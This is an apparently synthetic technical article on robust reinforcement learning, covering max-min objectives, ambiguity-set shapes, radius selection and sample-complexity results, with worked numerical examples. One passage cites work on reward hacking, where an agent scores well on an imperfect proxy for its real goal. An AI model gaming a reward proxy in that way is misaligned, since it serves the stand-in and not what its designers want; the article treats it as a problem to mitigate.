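# Robust reinforcement learning: multiple equilibria, convergence and ambiguity sets in max-min problems

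## What does robust reinforcement learning try to compute?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program or a robot's controller, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Robust reinforcement learning is used when the designer knows the environment only roughly. An engineer may have estimated it from a limited record of past behaviour, or built a simulator whose friction and masses are slightly off. A decision rule tuned to such an estimate can do badly in the real environment. Iyengar (2002) observed in *Robust dynamic programming* that the optimal rule is quite sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities, and that practitioners at the time ignored those errors. The robust approach replaces the single estimate with a set of plausible environments and looks for the rule with the best worst-case result across that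 set.

### The decision problem

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition kernel $P$, a reward function $r$, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a distribution over starting states. In state $s$, the agent picks an action $a$. The next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$, regardless of earlier states and actions, and the agent receives the reward $r(s,a,s')$. The discount factor is at least 0 and less than 1, and a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$.

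A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy looks only at the current state, while a history-dependent one may use every state and action so far. Either sort can be deterministic, or randomised, in which case it gives a probability for each action. If $r_t$ is the reward collected at step $t$, the quantity to maximise is the expected discounted return, an average over the chance in both the policy and the transitions:

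$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\bigr]$$

The value function $v(s)$ is the same expectation for a process that starts in state $s$, so the return is just the average of $v$ over the starting states. For a stationary policy the values satisfy a one-step equation, on which most of the exact algorithms rest:

$$v(s)=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\bigr]$$

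With a known kernel and finitely many states and actions, there is a stationary, deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state.

### The max-min problem

Now suppose that the kernel is uncertain and that the designer can only name an ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$ of candidates. A simple choice is every kernel whose entries lie within some radius $\epsilon$ of the nominal model, the single best estimate. The robust problem is then

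$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;R(\pi,P)$$

The inner minimum is the worst-case return of the policy $\pi$, and a robust policy maximizes it. When rewards are also uncertain, $P$ stands for both the kernel and the rewards. The objective has hardly changed in decades, and *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still states it in this form. The terminology varies more. Many papers write "uncertainty set", but Iyengar preferred "ambiguity" because decision analysts use "uncertainty" for random quantities with known probabilities, and here the probabilities are unknown. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) formally defines an uncertainty set as a set of kernels and an ambiguity set as a set of probability distributions over kernels.

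If the true environment belongs to the set, the robust policy is guaranteed to earn at least its worst-case return over the set. If the designer uses data and a method that produces a set containing the true environment with probability 95%, the guarantee holds with probability at least 95%. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) leaves this result as an exercise.

The drawback is that the robust problem can lose the well-behaved structure of the ordinary one. Grand-Clément gives a small example. From a starting state, one of two actions leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, and both states lead back to the start. The ambiguity set contains two models, which differ in which action leads to the good state. Any deterministic stationary policy therefore earns nothing in one of them. The best stationary policy tosses a fair coin at every visit to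 the start, which is worth about 2.37 with discount factor $\gamma=0.9$. A policy with memory can toss the coin only on the first visit, then keep the chosen action if it led to the good state and switch to the other if it did not. This is worth about 4.29 in either model.

Memory helps in this example only because the model stays fixed for the whole run. If the model could change at every visit, the first observation would reveal nothing about the next. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui treat stationary and time-varying uncertainty as separate problems. They note that the stationary version suits statistical estimation better, but the time-varying version is easier to solve.

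### A game against the environment

Researchers often interpret the max-min problem as a zero-sum game between the agent, who picks the policy, and an adversary (often called "nature"), who picks the model to make the return low. The adversary is a device for computing a minimum, so the real environment need not be hostile.

A one-step example can introduce the game-theoretic terms. A driver must choose a speed without knowing whether the road is dry or icy, so the ambiguity set contains two models, one for each condition.

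| | Dry road | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 10 | 0 |
| Drive slowly | 6 | 5 |

Driving fast has a worst-case return of 0 and driving slowly has a worst-case return of 5, so the max-min choice is to drive slowly. Randomising does not help, because a driver who goes fast with probability $x$ earns $5(1-x)$ on ice, which is highest at $x=0$.

A best response is a choice that is optimal for one player when the other's choice is held fixed. The driver's best response is to go fast on a dry road and slowly on ice. The adversary's best response is ice whether the driver goes fast or slowly. Slow driving and ice are best responses to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits first and the other responds after seeing the commitment. Iyengar reads the robust objective this way: the decision maker chooses a policy, and the adversary observes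 it and then picks the probabilities. The order makes no difference in the driving example, because if the adversary committed first, it would choose ice, the driver would go slowly, and the return would still be 5.

In other games, the order of moves matters, and so does what the adversary sees. Suilen, Badings and colleagues, in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe a single choice between actions $a$ and $b$, each of which pays either 50 or 100. The probability $p$, which can be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, is the chance of the low payoff under $a$ and of the high payoff under $b$. An adversary that sees the action sets $p$ to 0.9 against $a$ and to 0.1 against $b$, so the agent expects 55 either way. If the adversary must choose $p$ without seeing the action, its best choice is $p=0.5$, and the agent expects 75. The agent can also guarantee an expected 75 by choosing between the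 actions with a fair coin, since their average payoff is 75 for every $p$. This works even if the adversary knows about the coin, provided it does not see how the coin lands. Defining the "worst case" therefore requires specifying who moves when and with what information. The order of moves makes no difference under strong duality, a condition from the theory of equilibria.

### Three lines of research

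Three bodies of work share this formula, or something close to it, and they differ mainly in what they let the adversary change.

The oldest formulation uses an explicit ambiguity set. Silver studied imprecisely known processes in a 1963 MIT technical report, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, but historians of the field usually start with Satia and Lave's *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (1973). It contains a max-min version of the problem, an optimistic max-max version and a Bayesian one. In White and Eldeib's *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (1994), a finite list of linear inequalities bounds the probabilities for each state and action. Such sets were convenient to write down, but Ou and Bi criticize them because they require heavy computation and can represent statistical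 error so poorly that the resulting policies are far too conservative.

The modern form dates from two very similar treatments published independently, Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005). Both built the ambiguity set from the statistics of the estimate, for instance by including every kernel that makes the observed data sufficiently likely. Both also found that if the set satisfies an independence condition called rectangularity, a robust version of ordinary dynamic programming takes only slightly more computation than the original. In a path-planning example, Nilim and El Ghaoui report that the robust strategy gave a much better worst-case expected travel time, even with only a crude guess at the level of uncertainty.

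In this line of work, the adversary usually controls the transition probabilities, and the rewards are known. Grand-Clément regards uncertain rewards as the somewhat easier case, but they matter in their own right. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies the max-min idea to reward hacking, where an agent scores well on an imperfect stand-in for the real goal. The adversary chooses the true reward from those that correlate with the stand-in.

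Training against a learned adversary comes instead from H-infinity control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers for the worst disturbance. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Morimoto and Doya, 2000) applied this idea to reinforcement learning with an algorithm that estimates the worst disturbance and the best control together. In a pendulum swing-up task, the resulting controller handled changes in weight and friction that a standard one could not.

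Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, did the same with neural networks on simulated robots. Their adversary is a second policy that pushes on chosen points of the body, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper, and gains whatever reward the agent loses. They reason that many modelling errors act like extra forces, so a walker trained on carpet against well-aimed pushes should also manage on ice. The ambiguity set is implicit. Each fixed adversary policy, averaged over its pushes, gives a particular transition kernel, and the limit on the force acts as the set's radius. If the limit is too high, the adversary can always prevent the agent from completing the task, and if it is zero, the method reduces to ordinary training. Whether the resulting set resembles the errors that occur in practice depends on where the designer lets the adversary push.

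A later survey, also titled *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), sorts the field by what the adversary alters. This includes transition probabilities, disturbing forces, the agent's actions on their way to the environment, and the agent's observations, which the adversary can distort without changing the environment itself. *UACER* (2025) continues the adversarial approach, keeping the two-player zero-sum game and using several value estimates for each player. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), robust learning with an explicit set gives exact worst-case guarantees when the states and actions fit in a table, whereas the method of Pinto and colleagues is practical for continuous control but has no formal guarantee.

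The third line of work lets the adversary choose whole training environments. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) starts from an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and has the adversary set them. The plain max-min objective fails here because the adversary can wall off the goal, so that every policy fails equally and the agent has nothing to learn from. The paper therefore uses regret, the gap between the best return attainable in an environment and the return the agent got. An impossible maze has zero regret, so the adversary gains nothing by building one.

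This changes the problem, as the driving example shows. Slow driving has a regret of 4 on a dry road, and fast driving has a regret of 5 on ice. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret drives fast with probability 4/9, which keeps the regret at about 2.2 in both cases. Its return on ice is only about 2.8, whereas slow driving guarantees 5. In exchange, according to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), an agent at a Nash equilibrium of the regret version can solve every solvable level under certain conditions on the rewards. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out that computing exact regret requires the optimal policy for each environment, which can't be found in complex settings, so practical methods use proxies. Dennis and colleagues train a second agent and use the gap between the two agents'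 returns as a proxy. *COvolve* (2026) also sets up a zero-sum game, in which large language models generate both the policies and the environments.

### What the formula leaves open

The robust choice depends on which models are in the ambiguity set. If a forecast rules out ice, the driver's set shrinks to the dry road and the robust choice changes from slow to fast. The max-min problem takes the set as given, so somebody has to choose it before the optimisation starts.

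A max-min problem can have several solutions, and the worst-case criterion doesn't determine which one the agent should use. Suppose the driver can also choose a middle speed, with a return of 8 on a dry road and 5 on ice. Its worst-case return is 5, the same as for driving slowly, so both speeds solve the max-min problem, although on reflection nobody would choose the slower one.

An algorithm that alternates between the players' best responses may never reach a robust policy. In the game with payoffs of 50 and 100, if each player in turn switches to a deterministic best response, the agent plays $a$, the adversary moves $p$ to 0.9, the agent switches to $b$, the adversary moves $p$ to 0.1, and the agent returns to $a$, so the cycle repeats forever. In larger problems, the return is in general neither concave in the policy nor convex in the kernel. Grand-Clément shows that for some convex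 ambiguity sets, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard.

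## How is an ambiguity set built, and what does each choice imply?

The designer of an ambiguity set chooses a centre, a shape and a radius. The centre is normally the nominal model, which comes from data or a simulator. The shape is a rule for measuring how far another model lies from the centre, and the radius caps that distance. Most sets let the adversary choose a model separately for each state-action pair, so it is enough to look at one pair at a time.

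Write $\hat p(s')$ for the nominal probability of moving to $s'$, $v(s')$ for the value of being there, and $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ for the distributions that the set allows at this pair. The adversary looks for the lowest expected next value, or worst-case mean:

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')$$

An algorithm for the robust problem solves a small minimisation over the ambiguity set many times, so a useful shape for the set must make this minimisation fast to solve as well as have a sensible meaning. Most fast solutions use duality, which replaces a search over distributions with a search over a single number.

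One example illustrates all the shapes of ambiguity set. Three next states have values 10, 4 and 0 and nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the nominal mean is 6.2.

### Limits on how much probability moves

The total variation distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. The set of radius $\epsilon$ is

$$\mathcal{P}_{sa}=\Bigl\{p:\tfrac12\sum_{s'}|p(s')-\hat p(s')|\le\epsilon\Bigr\}$$

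The adversary takes $\epsilon$ of probability from the most valuable states and gives it to the least valuable one. With a radius of 0.1, the probabilities become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the worst-case mean is 5.2. The dual appears in Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*:

$$\max_{\alpha}\Bigl\{\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\min(v(s'),\alpha)-\epsilon\bigl(\alpha-\min_{s'}v(s')\bigr)\Bigr\}$$

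Here $\alpha$ is a cap on the values, set between the lowest and the highest. In the example the best cap is 10, which leaves the values unchanged, and the formula gives $6.2-0.1\times10=5.2$. If the radius were above 0.5, the adversary would remove all the probability from the highest-value state and start taking it from the next one, and the best cap would drop to 4.

A contamination set mixes the nominal distribution with an arbitrary one:

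$$\mathcal{P}_{sa}=\{(1-\epsilon)\hat p+\epsilon q:\;q\text{ any distribution}\}$$

The adversary puts all of $q$ on the worst state, so the worst-case mean is $(1-\epsilon)$ times the nominal mean plus $\epsilon$ times the lowest value. With $\epsilon=0.1$ this is 5.58, which is higher than 5.2 because the adversary has to take probability from every state in proportion, including the worst one.

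With this form, if $\epsilon$ is the same for every state and action, the term containing the lowest value is a constant and can't affect which action is best. The robust policy is therefore the optimal policy for the ordinary problem with discount factor $\gamma(1-\epsilon)$, which is 0.891 for $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.1$. This makes the agent more short-sighted rather than more cautious about particular risky transitions.

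Norm balls bound the length of the difference $p-\hat p$. The 1-norm adds up the absolute changes, so a 1-norm ball of radius 0.2 is the same set as a total variation ball of radius 0.1. The 2-norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ∞-norm is the largest single change. Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use a result that turns the worst case over such a ball into a subtraction:

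$$\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')v(s')-\epsilon\,\kappa(v)$$

The penalty $\kappa(v)$ measures how spread out the values are. For the 1-norm, it is half the gap between the highest and lowest values. In the example this half-gap is 5, and a radius of 0.2 again gives a worst-case expected value of 5.2. For the 2-norm, the penalty is the Euclidean distance of the values from their unweighted average. This is about 7.12 in the example, and a radius of 0.1 gives a worst-case expected value of 5.49.

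The subtraction takes little computation, but it leaves out the constraint that probabilities cannot be negative. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this may let in absurd models and make policies too cautious. The effect can be large. Suppose there is also a state worth 100 that the nominal model never reaches from here. Half the gap between the highest and lowest state values is now 50, and the 1-norm formula gives $6.2-0.2\times50=-3.8$, which is lower than the value of any state because the formula has assigned the new state a probability of −0.1. With the constraint included, the worst-case value is still 5.2.

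State values affect which norm suits a problem. Russel and colleagues (2019), cited by Ou and Bi, say that an ∞-norm set is likely to do better than a 1-norm set when only a few states have non-zero value.

### Limits on relative change

A φ-divergence measures change relative to the nominal probability:

$$D(p,\hat p)=\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')}\right)$$

The function $\varphi$ is convex and zero at 1, where $p=\hat p$. The choice $\varphi(t)=(t-1)^2$ gives the chi-square divergence, and $\varphi(t)=t\log t-t+1$ gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which simplifies to $\sum p\log(p/\hat p)$. Under the chi-square divergence, adding 0.01 to a state's probability increases the divergence 200 times as much if its nominal probability is 0.001 as if it is 0.2.

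For the chi-square set, Shi and colleagues give the dual

$$\max_\alpha\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[\min(v,\alpha)]-\sqrt{\epsilon\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat p}(\min(v,\alpha))}\Bigr\}$$

When the radius $\epsilon$ is small, the cap has no effect, and the worst case is the nominal mean minus $\sqrt\epsilon$ standard deviations. In the example, the variance is 16.36 and the standard deviation is about 4.04, so a radius of 0.01 gives a worst case of $6.2-0.1\times4.04$, or about 5.80.

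For the KL set, the dual in Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, is

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Bigl\{-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\bigl[e^{-v/\lambda}\bigr]-\lambda\epsilon\Bigr\}$$

The adversary multiplies each nominal probability by $e^{-v/\lambda}$ and rescales, so the factor applied to a state's probability falls gradually as its value $v$ rises. With a radius of 0.01, the best $\lambda$ is about 29, the probabilities become roughly 0.43, 0.32 and 0.25, and the worst-case mean is about 5.62.

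This is lower than the chi-square figure of 5.80 for the same radius, but the two radii are on different scales. For small changes the chi-square divergence is about twice the KL divergence, so the comparable chi-square radius is about 0.02, which gives 5.63. A statement such as "robust at radius 0.01" therefore means little without the name of the divergence.

When the radius is large enough, the worst case no longer depends on the nominal probabilities. Wang and colleagues prove that once the KL radius reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive nominal probability, the adversary can send the agent to the worst possible next state with certainty. In the example, this threshold is $\log5\approx1.61$ for KL, 4 for the chi-square divergence and 0.8 for total variation.

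Computing time is now less of a reason to prefer one shape of ambiguity set over another. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) gives algorithms for the harder case, in which the actions available in a state share one budget. For 1-norm, 2-norm and φ-divergence sets, these algorithms are several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary Markov decision process.

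### Physical distance and hidden parameters

None of the measures so far takes account of what the states are. If a state is a robot's position, moving its landing point by a centimetre costs as much as moving it across the room. The Wasserstein distance includes the geometry. The designer specifies a cost $c(s,s')$ for carrying a unit of probability from $s$ to $s'$, and the distance between two distributions is the cheapest total cost of turning one into the other. Putting a price $\lambda$ on transport gives the dual of the worst-case problem:

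$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Bigl\{\sum_s\hat p(s)\min_{s'}\bigl[v(s')+\lambda c(s,s')\bigr]-\lambda\epsilon\Bigr\}$$

Suppose the three next states lie in a row, one step apart, with values 10, 4 and 0 in that order. Moving probability from the first state to the second lowers the mean by 6 per unit of probability, while moving it from the second to the third lowers the mean by only 4. With a budget of 0.1, the adversary therefore moves 0.1 of probability from the first state to the second, and the worst-case mean is 5.6. If every pair of states were one step apart, the set would be the total variation set and the worst-case mean would be 5.2.

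Parametric sets describe the uncertainty through bounds or a few underlying quantities. The oldest kind, which Satia and Lave used, gives each probability a lower and an upper limit. The adversary starts from the lower limits and assigns the remaining probability to the worst states first. With limits 0.1 above and below the nominal probabilities, the example gives 5.2.

Ou and Bi describe an ambiguity set from Osogami (2012) that is set by a single number, a cap on the ratio $p(s')/\hat p(s')$. If the cap is $1/0.9$, the worst-case mean is the average over the worst 90% of outcomes, which is 5.78. This kind of average is also a standard measure of financial risk, which links robustness to risk aversion.

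In other parametric sets, the probabilities are functions of a parameter such as mean demand or the slipperiness of a floor. Suppose a slip of size $\theta$ takes probability $\theta$ from the best state and splits it equally between the other two. If $\theta$ can be anything up to 0.1, the worst-case mean is 5.4 rather than 5.2, because the adversary can no longer send all the lost probability to the worst state. Ou and Bi also describe work by Black and colleagues (2022), who fit a family of distributions by maximum likelihood and use a confidence region for its parameters as the set. Such a set is less cautious if the family is right, but it doesn't protect against errors the family can't represent.

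### Next states that the nominal model rules out

The shapes differ most when the nominal model omits a bad state. This would happen if the example had a fourth next state, a crash worth −20, with nominal probability zero.

| Set | Radius | Worst-case mean | With the crash state added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 5.20 | 3.20 |
| Contamination | 0.1 | 5.58 | 3.58 |
| 2-norm ball | 0.1 | 5.49 | 3.95 |
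| Wasserstein, crash one step past the state worth 0 | 0.1 | 5.60 | 4.20 |
| Wasserstein, crash ten steps past it | 0.1 | 5.60 | 5.60 |
| Chi-square | 0.01 | 5.80 | 5.80 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.01 | 5.62 | 5.62 |
| Ratio cap | 1/0.9 | 5.78 | 5.78 |

With a chi-square or KL set, the agent ignores the crash completely, however bad it is. This is an advantage if the designer knows that the transition is impossible. But if the transition is missing only because the data set was small or the simulator left it out, the robust policy offers no protection against it. With a Wasserstein set, the adversary can move probability to the crash, but the farther away the crash is, the less probability it can move. Interval and other parametric sets include the crash only if the designer's limits or chosen family give the new state some probability.

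An ambiguity set built from a φ-divergence can include distributions that put probability on states with nominal probability zero only if $\varphi(t)$ grows at most linearly. Putting probability $a$ on such a state adds $a$ times the limit of $\varphi(t)/t$, as $t$ goes to infinity, to the divergence. This limit is infinite for the chi-square and KL divergences, but it is 1 for the Burg entropy, which is the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped. Ou and Bi describe being restricted to the nominal support (the states with positive nominal probability) as a weakness of φ-divergences in general, but the Burg entropy, which is in their list, doesn't have it.

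Burg entropy is the natural measure for an ambiguity set built from observed data, because the distributions that make the observed counts sufficiently likely form a Burg entropy ball around the observed frequencies. Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, use sets of this kind. Such a set lets the adversary use transitions absent from the data, which is reasonable, since crashes may still be possible after a hundred trials without one.

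Papers define total variation sets differently. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, point out that earlier work on data requirements used a definition that implicitly kept the adversary on the nominal support. They prove that the same dual holds without this restriction. In fact, the dual above fits only the unrestricted set, because its last term uses the lowest value among all states. In the crash example, this dual gives 3.2, whereas an adversary confined to the nominal support could lower the value only to 5.2.

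### How large should the radius be?

If the nominal model comes from counting transitions, statistics can supply the radius. Let $S$ and $A$ be the numbers of states and actions, and suppose the designer has $n$ observations of every state-action pair. A standard inequality, which Ou and Bi take from Weissman and colleagues (2003), leads to the 1-norm radius

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}}$$

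With this radius, the set contains the true kernel with probability at least $1-\delta$. In a problem with three states and two actions, a total variation radius of 0.1 at 95% confidence requires 344 observations per state-action pair. With 100 states it requires about 3,900, because the factor $2^S$ makes the requirement grow in proportion to the number of states. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) shows that $2^S$ shrinks to $S$ if the designer already knows how the states rank by value, which would reduce the requirement for 100 states to about 650.

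Containing the true kernel $P^\star$ is what makes the worst-case return a valid lower bound, and the proof takes two lines:

$$P^\star\in\mathcal{P}\;\Longrightarrow\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P)\le R(\pi,P^\star)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi$$

$$\Pr\Bigl[\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P)\le R(\pi,P^\star)\text{ for every }\pi\Bigr]\ge\Pr\bigl[P^\star\in\mathcal{P}\bigr]\ge1-\delta$$

The first line holds because the minimum over a set is never more than the value at any of its members. The bound must hold for every policy at once because the designer uses the same data to choose the policy and to compute its bound. A bound that held only for each policy separately could fail for the one the optimisation picks.

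This is a percentile guarantee, and Petrik and Russell call the computed figure a safe return estimate. If the estimate is low, an organisation may decide to keep its existing policy or collect more data before deploying a new one.

Other ways of setting the radius give weaker guarantees. For likelihood sets, designers usually take the threshold from large-sample theory, which Petrik and Russell point out gives no guarantee for a finite sample. Often the designer has no statistical argument and, according to Shi and colleagues, picks a small ball around the nominal kernel by hand.

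A hand-picked radius may be the only option when the nominal model is a simulator. If the simulator has the wrong friction, more runs reduce the sampling error but don't correct the friction. The radius then has to cover a gap between the simulator and the real system that can't be measured from the training data, and the lower bound holds only on the assumption that the real system lies inside the set.

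### Smaller sets with the same guarantee

An ambiguity set that contains the true kernel gives a valid bound, but a set can also give a valid bound without containing it. If the true probabilities in the example are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, their total variation distance from the nominal ones is 0.2, so they lie outside the set of radius 0.1. The true mean is then 5.4, so the computed worst case of 5.2 is still a correct lower bound. Even a set with the single member (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) would give the same bound.

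Petrik and Russell state exactly what a valid bound requires. Let $\hat v$ be the robust value function of the chosen policy. For each state and the action that the policy takes there, it is enough that

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\hat v(s')\;\le\;\sum_{s'}p^\star(s')\hat v(s')$$

where $p^\star$ is the true distribution. If this holds, one step of the true Bellman equation starting from $\hat v$ can only raise the values. Further steps raise them again or leave them alone, and they converge to the policy's true value, which is therefore at least $\hat v$. The condition concerns one value function. A set that contains the true kernel satisfies it for all value functions and all policies at once, and the extra coverage makes the set larger than it has to be.

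To exploit this, Petrik and Russell use Bayesian statistics. They update a prior distribution over transition probabilities with the data to get a posterior, from which a computer can draw samples. Their simpler method still builds a region that contains the true transition probabilities. It centres a 1-norm ball on the posterior mean and picks the smallest radius that leaves out less than a fraction $\delta/(SA)$ of the posterior samples.

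The second method, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), drops the requirement that the set contain the true distribution. For a fixed value function, it finds the level that the mean under the true distribution exceeds with posterior probability $1-\delta/(SA)$. The set is safe for that value function if it contains at least one distribution whose mean is no higher than this level. Because the set and the value function depend on each other, RSVF keeps a list of candidate value functions and builds the smallest ball that is safe for all of them. It then solves the robust problem and checks whether the ball is also safe for the resulting value function. If it is not, RSVF adds that value function to the list and repeats the procedure. The procedure is not guaranteed to stop, but after a fixed number of rounds it can fall back on the simpler Bayesian sets.

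The running example illustrates the possible gain. It has three states, two actions and 100 observations, split 50, 30 and 20 among the next states. At 95% confidence, the standard formula with $2^S$ gives a total variation radius of about 0.185 and a worst-case mean of 4.35. With a uniform prior and known next-state values, the level that RSVF would use is about 5.2. The standard formula needs 344 observations to reach 5.2.

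In Petrik and Russell's simplest experiment, a single action led to five next states worth 1 to 5, and the results were averaged over 200 simulated data sets. The target was a bound that failed at most 5% of the time. Bounds from the standard formula and from the simpler Bayesian sets never failed, so both were more cautious than the target required. RSVF's bounds were the tightest of the three and failed 5% of the time. This test favoured the Bayesian methods because the true probabilities came from the prior those methods used.

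The results for whole decision problems were less clear-cut. On RiverSwim, a standard test problem, where the prior contained little information, the simpler Bayesian sets were only slightly better than the standard ones, but RSVF was significantly better. On a model of a growing animal population with an informative prior, both Bayesian methods gave tighter bounds, and RSVF's were again the tightest. No robust method's bound ever failed in either problem, so even RSVF was still too cautious. Unlike the standard formula's guarantee, the Bayesian guarantee also depends on the prior.

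### What the choice costs in data

A different question is how many observations an algorithm needs to find a good robust policy when the radius is fixed in advance. Theorists usually assume a generative model, meaning a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner asks about. The learner estimates the nominal kernel from the samples, draws the ambiguity set around the estimate and solves the robust problem. The policy should come within $\tau$ of the best worst-case return from every state, with rewards between 0 and 1. The results below omit constants and logarithmic factors. For an ordinary Markov decision process, the necessary and sufficient number of samples is

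$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\tau^2}$$

One might expect robustness to cost extra. Shi and colleagues found that it depends on the shape. For total variation sets, the necessary and sufficient number is

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\epsilon\}\,\tau^2}$$

This is never more than in the ordinary problem, and with $\gamma=0.99$ and a radius of $\epsilon=0.1$ it is ten times less. The proof uses the adversary's ability to send the agent from any state to the worst one with probability about $\epsilon$. This limits the gap in value between the best and worst states to at most about $1/\epsilon$, or 10 here, whereas in an ordinary problem it can be $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100. The saving is partly due to measuring error on the same scale in both problems, since an error of $\tau$ is a larger share of a gap of 10 than of a gap of 100.

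For chi-square sets, Shi and colleagues prove that the following number is enough:

$$\frac{SA(1+\epsilon)}{(1-\gamma)^4\tau^2}$$

They also prove that no method can do better at a radius of around 1, where the robust problem with $\gamma=0.99$ needs about 100 times as many samples as the ordinary one. For very large radii, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the radius. A calculation with two next states suggests why total variation and chi-square sets differ so much. If the bad state has nominal probability $p$, a total variation adversary raises it to $p+\epsilon$, and a small error in estimating $p$ stays small. A chi-square adversary raises it to $p+\sqrt{\epsilon p(1-p)}$. With a radius of 1, a nominal probability of 0.0001 becomes about 0.01, so the worst case depends on events that rarely appear in the sample.

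The KL case remained unclear for longer. The best earlier bound contained a factor of $1/p_{\min}$ even for a tiny radius, where the problem is almost an ordinary one. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues gave a bound that equals the one for the ordinary problem when the radius is below both $(1-\gamma)^2$ and $p_{\min}$. For $\gamma=0.99$, the first limit is 0.0001, far below the radius of 0.01 in the running example. At that radius, and with $p_{\min}=0.2$, the new upper bound is about 11 times the ordinary requirement. The corresponding lower bound is no higher than the ordinary one, so the true requirement is uncertain by roughly that factor.

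Wang and colleagues prove that rare transitions make learning harder at larger radii below $\log(1/p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest transition. One of their lower bounds exceeds the number of samples that ordinary reinforcement learning needs by a factor of $\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)/p_{\min}$, where $\epsilon$ is the radius. This factor is 10,000 when $\gamma=0.99$, $\epsilon=1$ and $p_{\min}=10^{-6}$. Once the radius passes $\log(1/p_{\min})$, the requirement becomes $SA/p_{\min}$ and no longer depends on the target accuracy $\tau$, because the learner only has to see each possible next state once.

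The summary by Wang and colleagues gives the same order for general norm balls as for total variation. For contamination sets, it lists only an upper bound, with $(1-\gamma)^5$ in the denominator. That bound is probably far from tight, because the contaminated problem has the same optimal policy as an ordinary one with a shorter horizon.

Often there is no generative model, only a fixed record of past behaviour. Learning offline from such a record involves two errors, because the nominal model can be estimated only imperfectly from the record and the real environment may differ from the nominal model. The algorithm in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, 2023) guards against both by evaluating a policy at its worst case over the nominal models that fit the data and over the ambiguity set around each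 of them. In the running example with 100 observations, the sampling radius of 0.185 and a deliberate radius of 0.1 add up to 0.285, and the worst-case mean falls to 3.35.

In return, Blanchet and colleagues only need data with good coverage of what the optimal robust policy would encounter in the nominal model and the perturbed models around it, whereas an earlier method needed enough observations of every state and action. The shortfall from the best worst-case return then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of recorded trajectories. They prove this rate for small tabular problems and for some large ones that need kernel methods or neural networks.

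Online learning, where the agent collects its own data by acting in the training environment, can be impossible. Suppose a state never occurs in training, but the adversary can reach it with probability $\epsilon$. If one action there is good and another is bad, training cannot reveal which is which. Lu and colleagues call this the curse of support shift. They prove that for total variation sets, some problems force every algorithm to accumulate a loss of order $\epsilon HK$ over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, so the average loss per episode never falls. With a generative model, the learner could query the missing state directly. Lu and colleagues also report a flaw in an earlier proof by Dong and colleagues (2022), who claimed to have solved the online problem for total variation sets.

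To fix this, they assume that some state has an optimal worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible. The adversary then gains nothing by using unknown states, since it can do as much harm by sending the agent to the zero-value state. The running example already has such a state, and its total variation figure of 5.2 is 0.9 times the ratio-cap figure of 5.78. In general, the total variation problem becomes a ratio-cap problem with heavier discounting, and a ratio cap keeps the agent within the nominal support.

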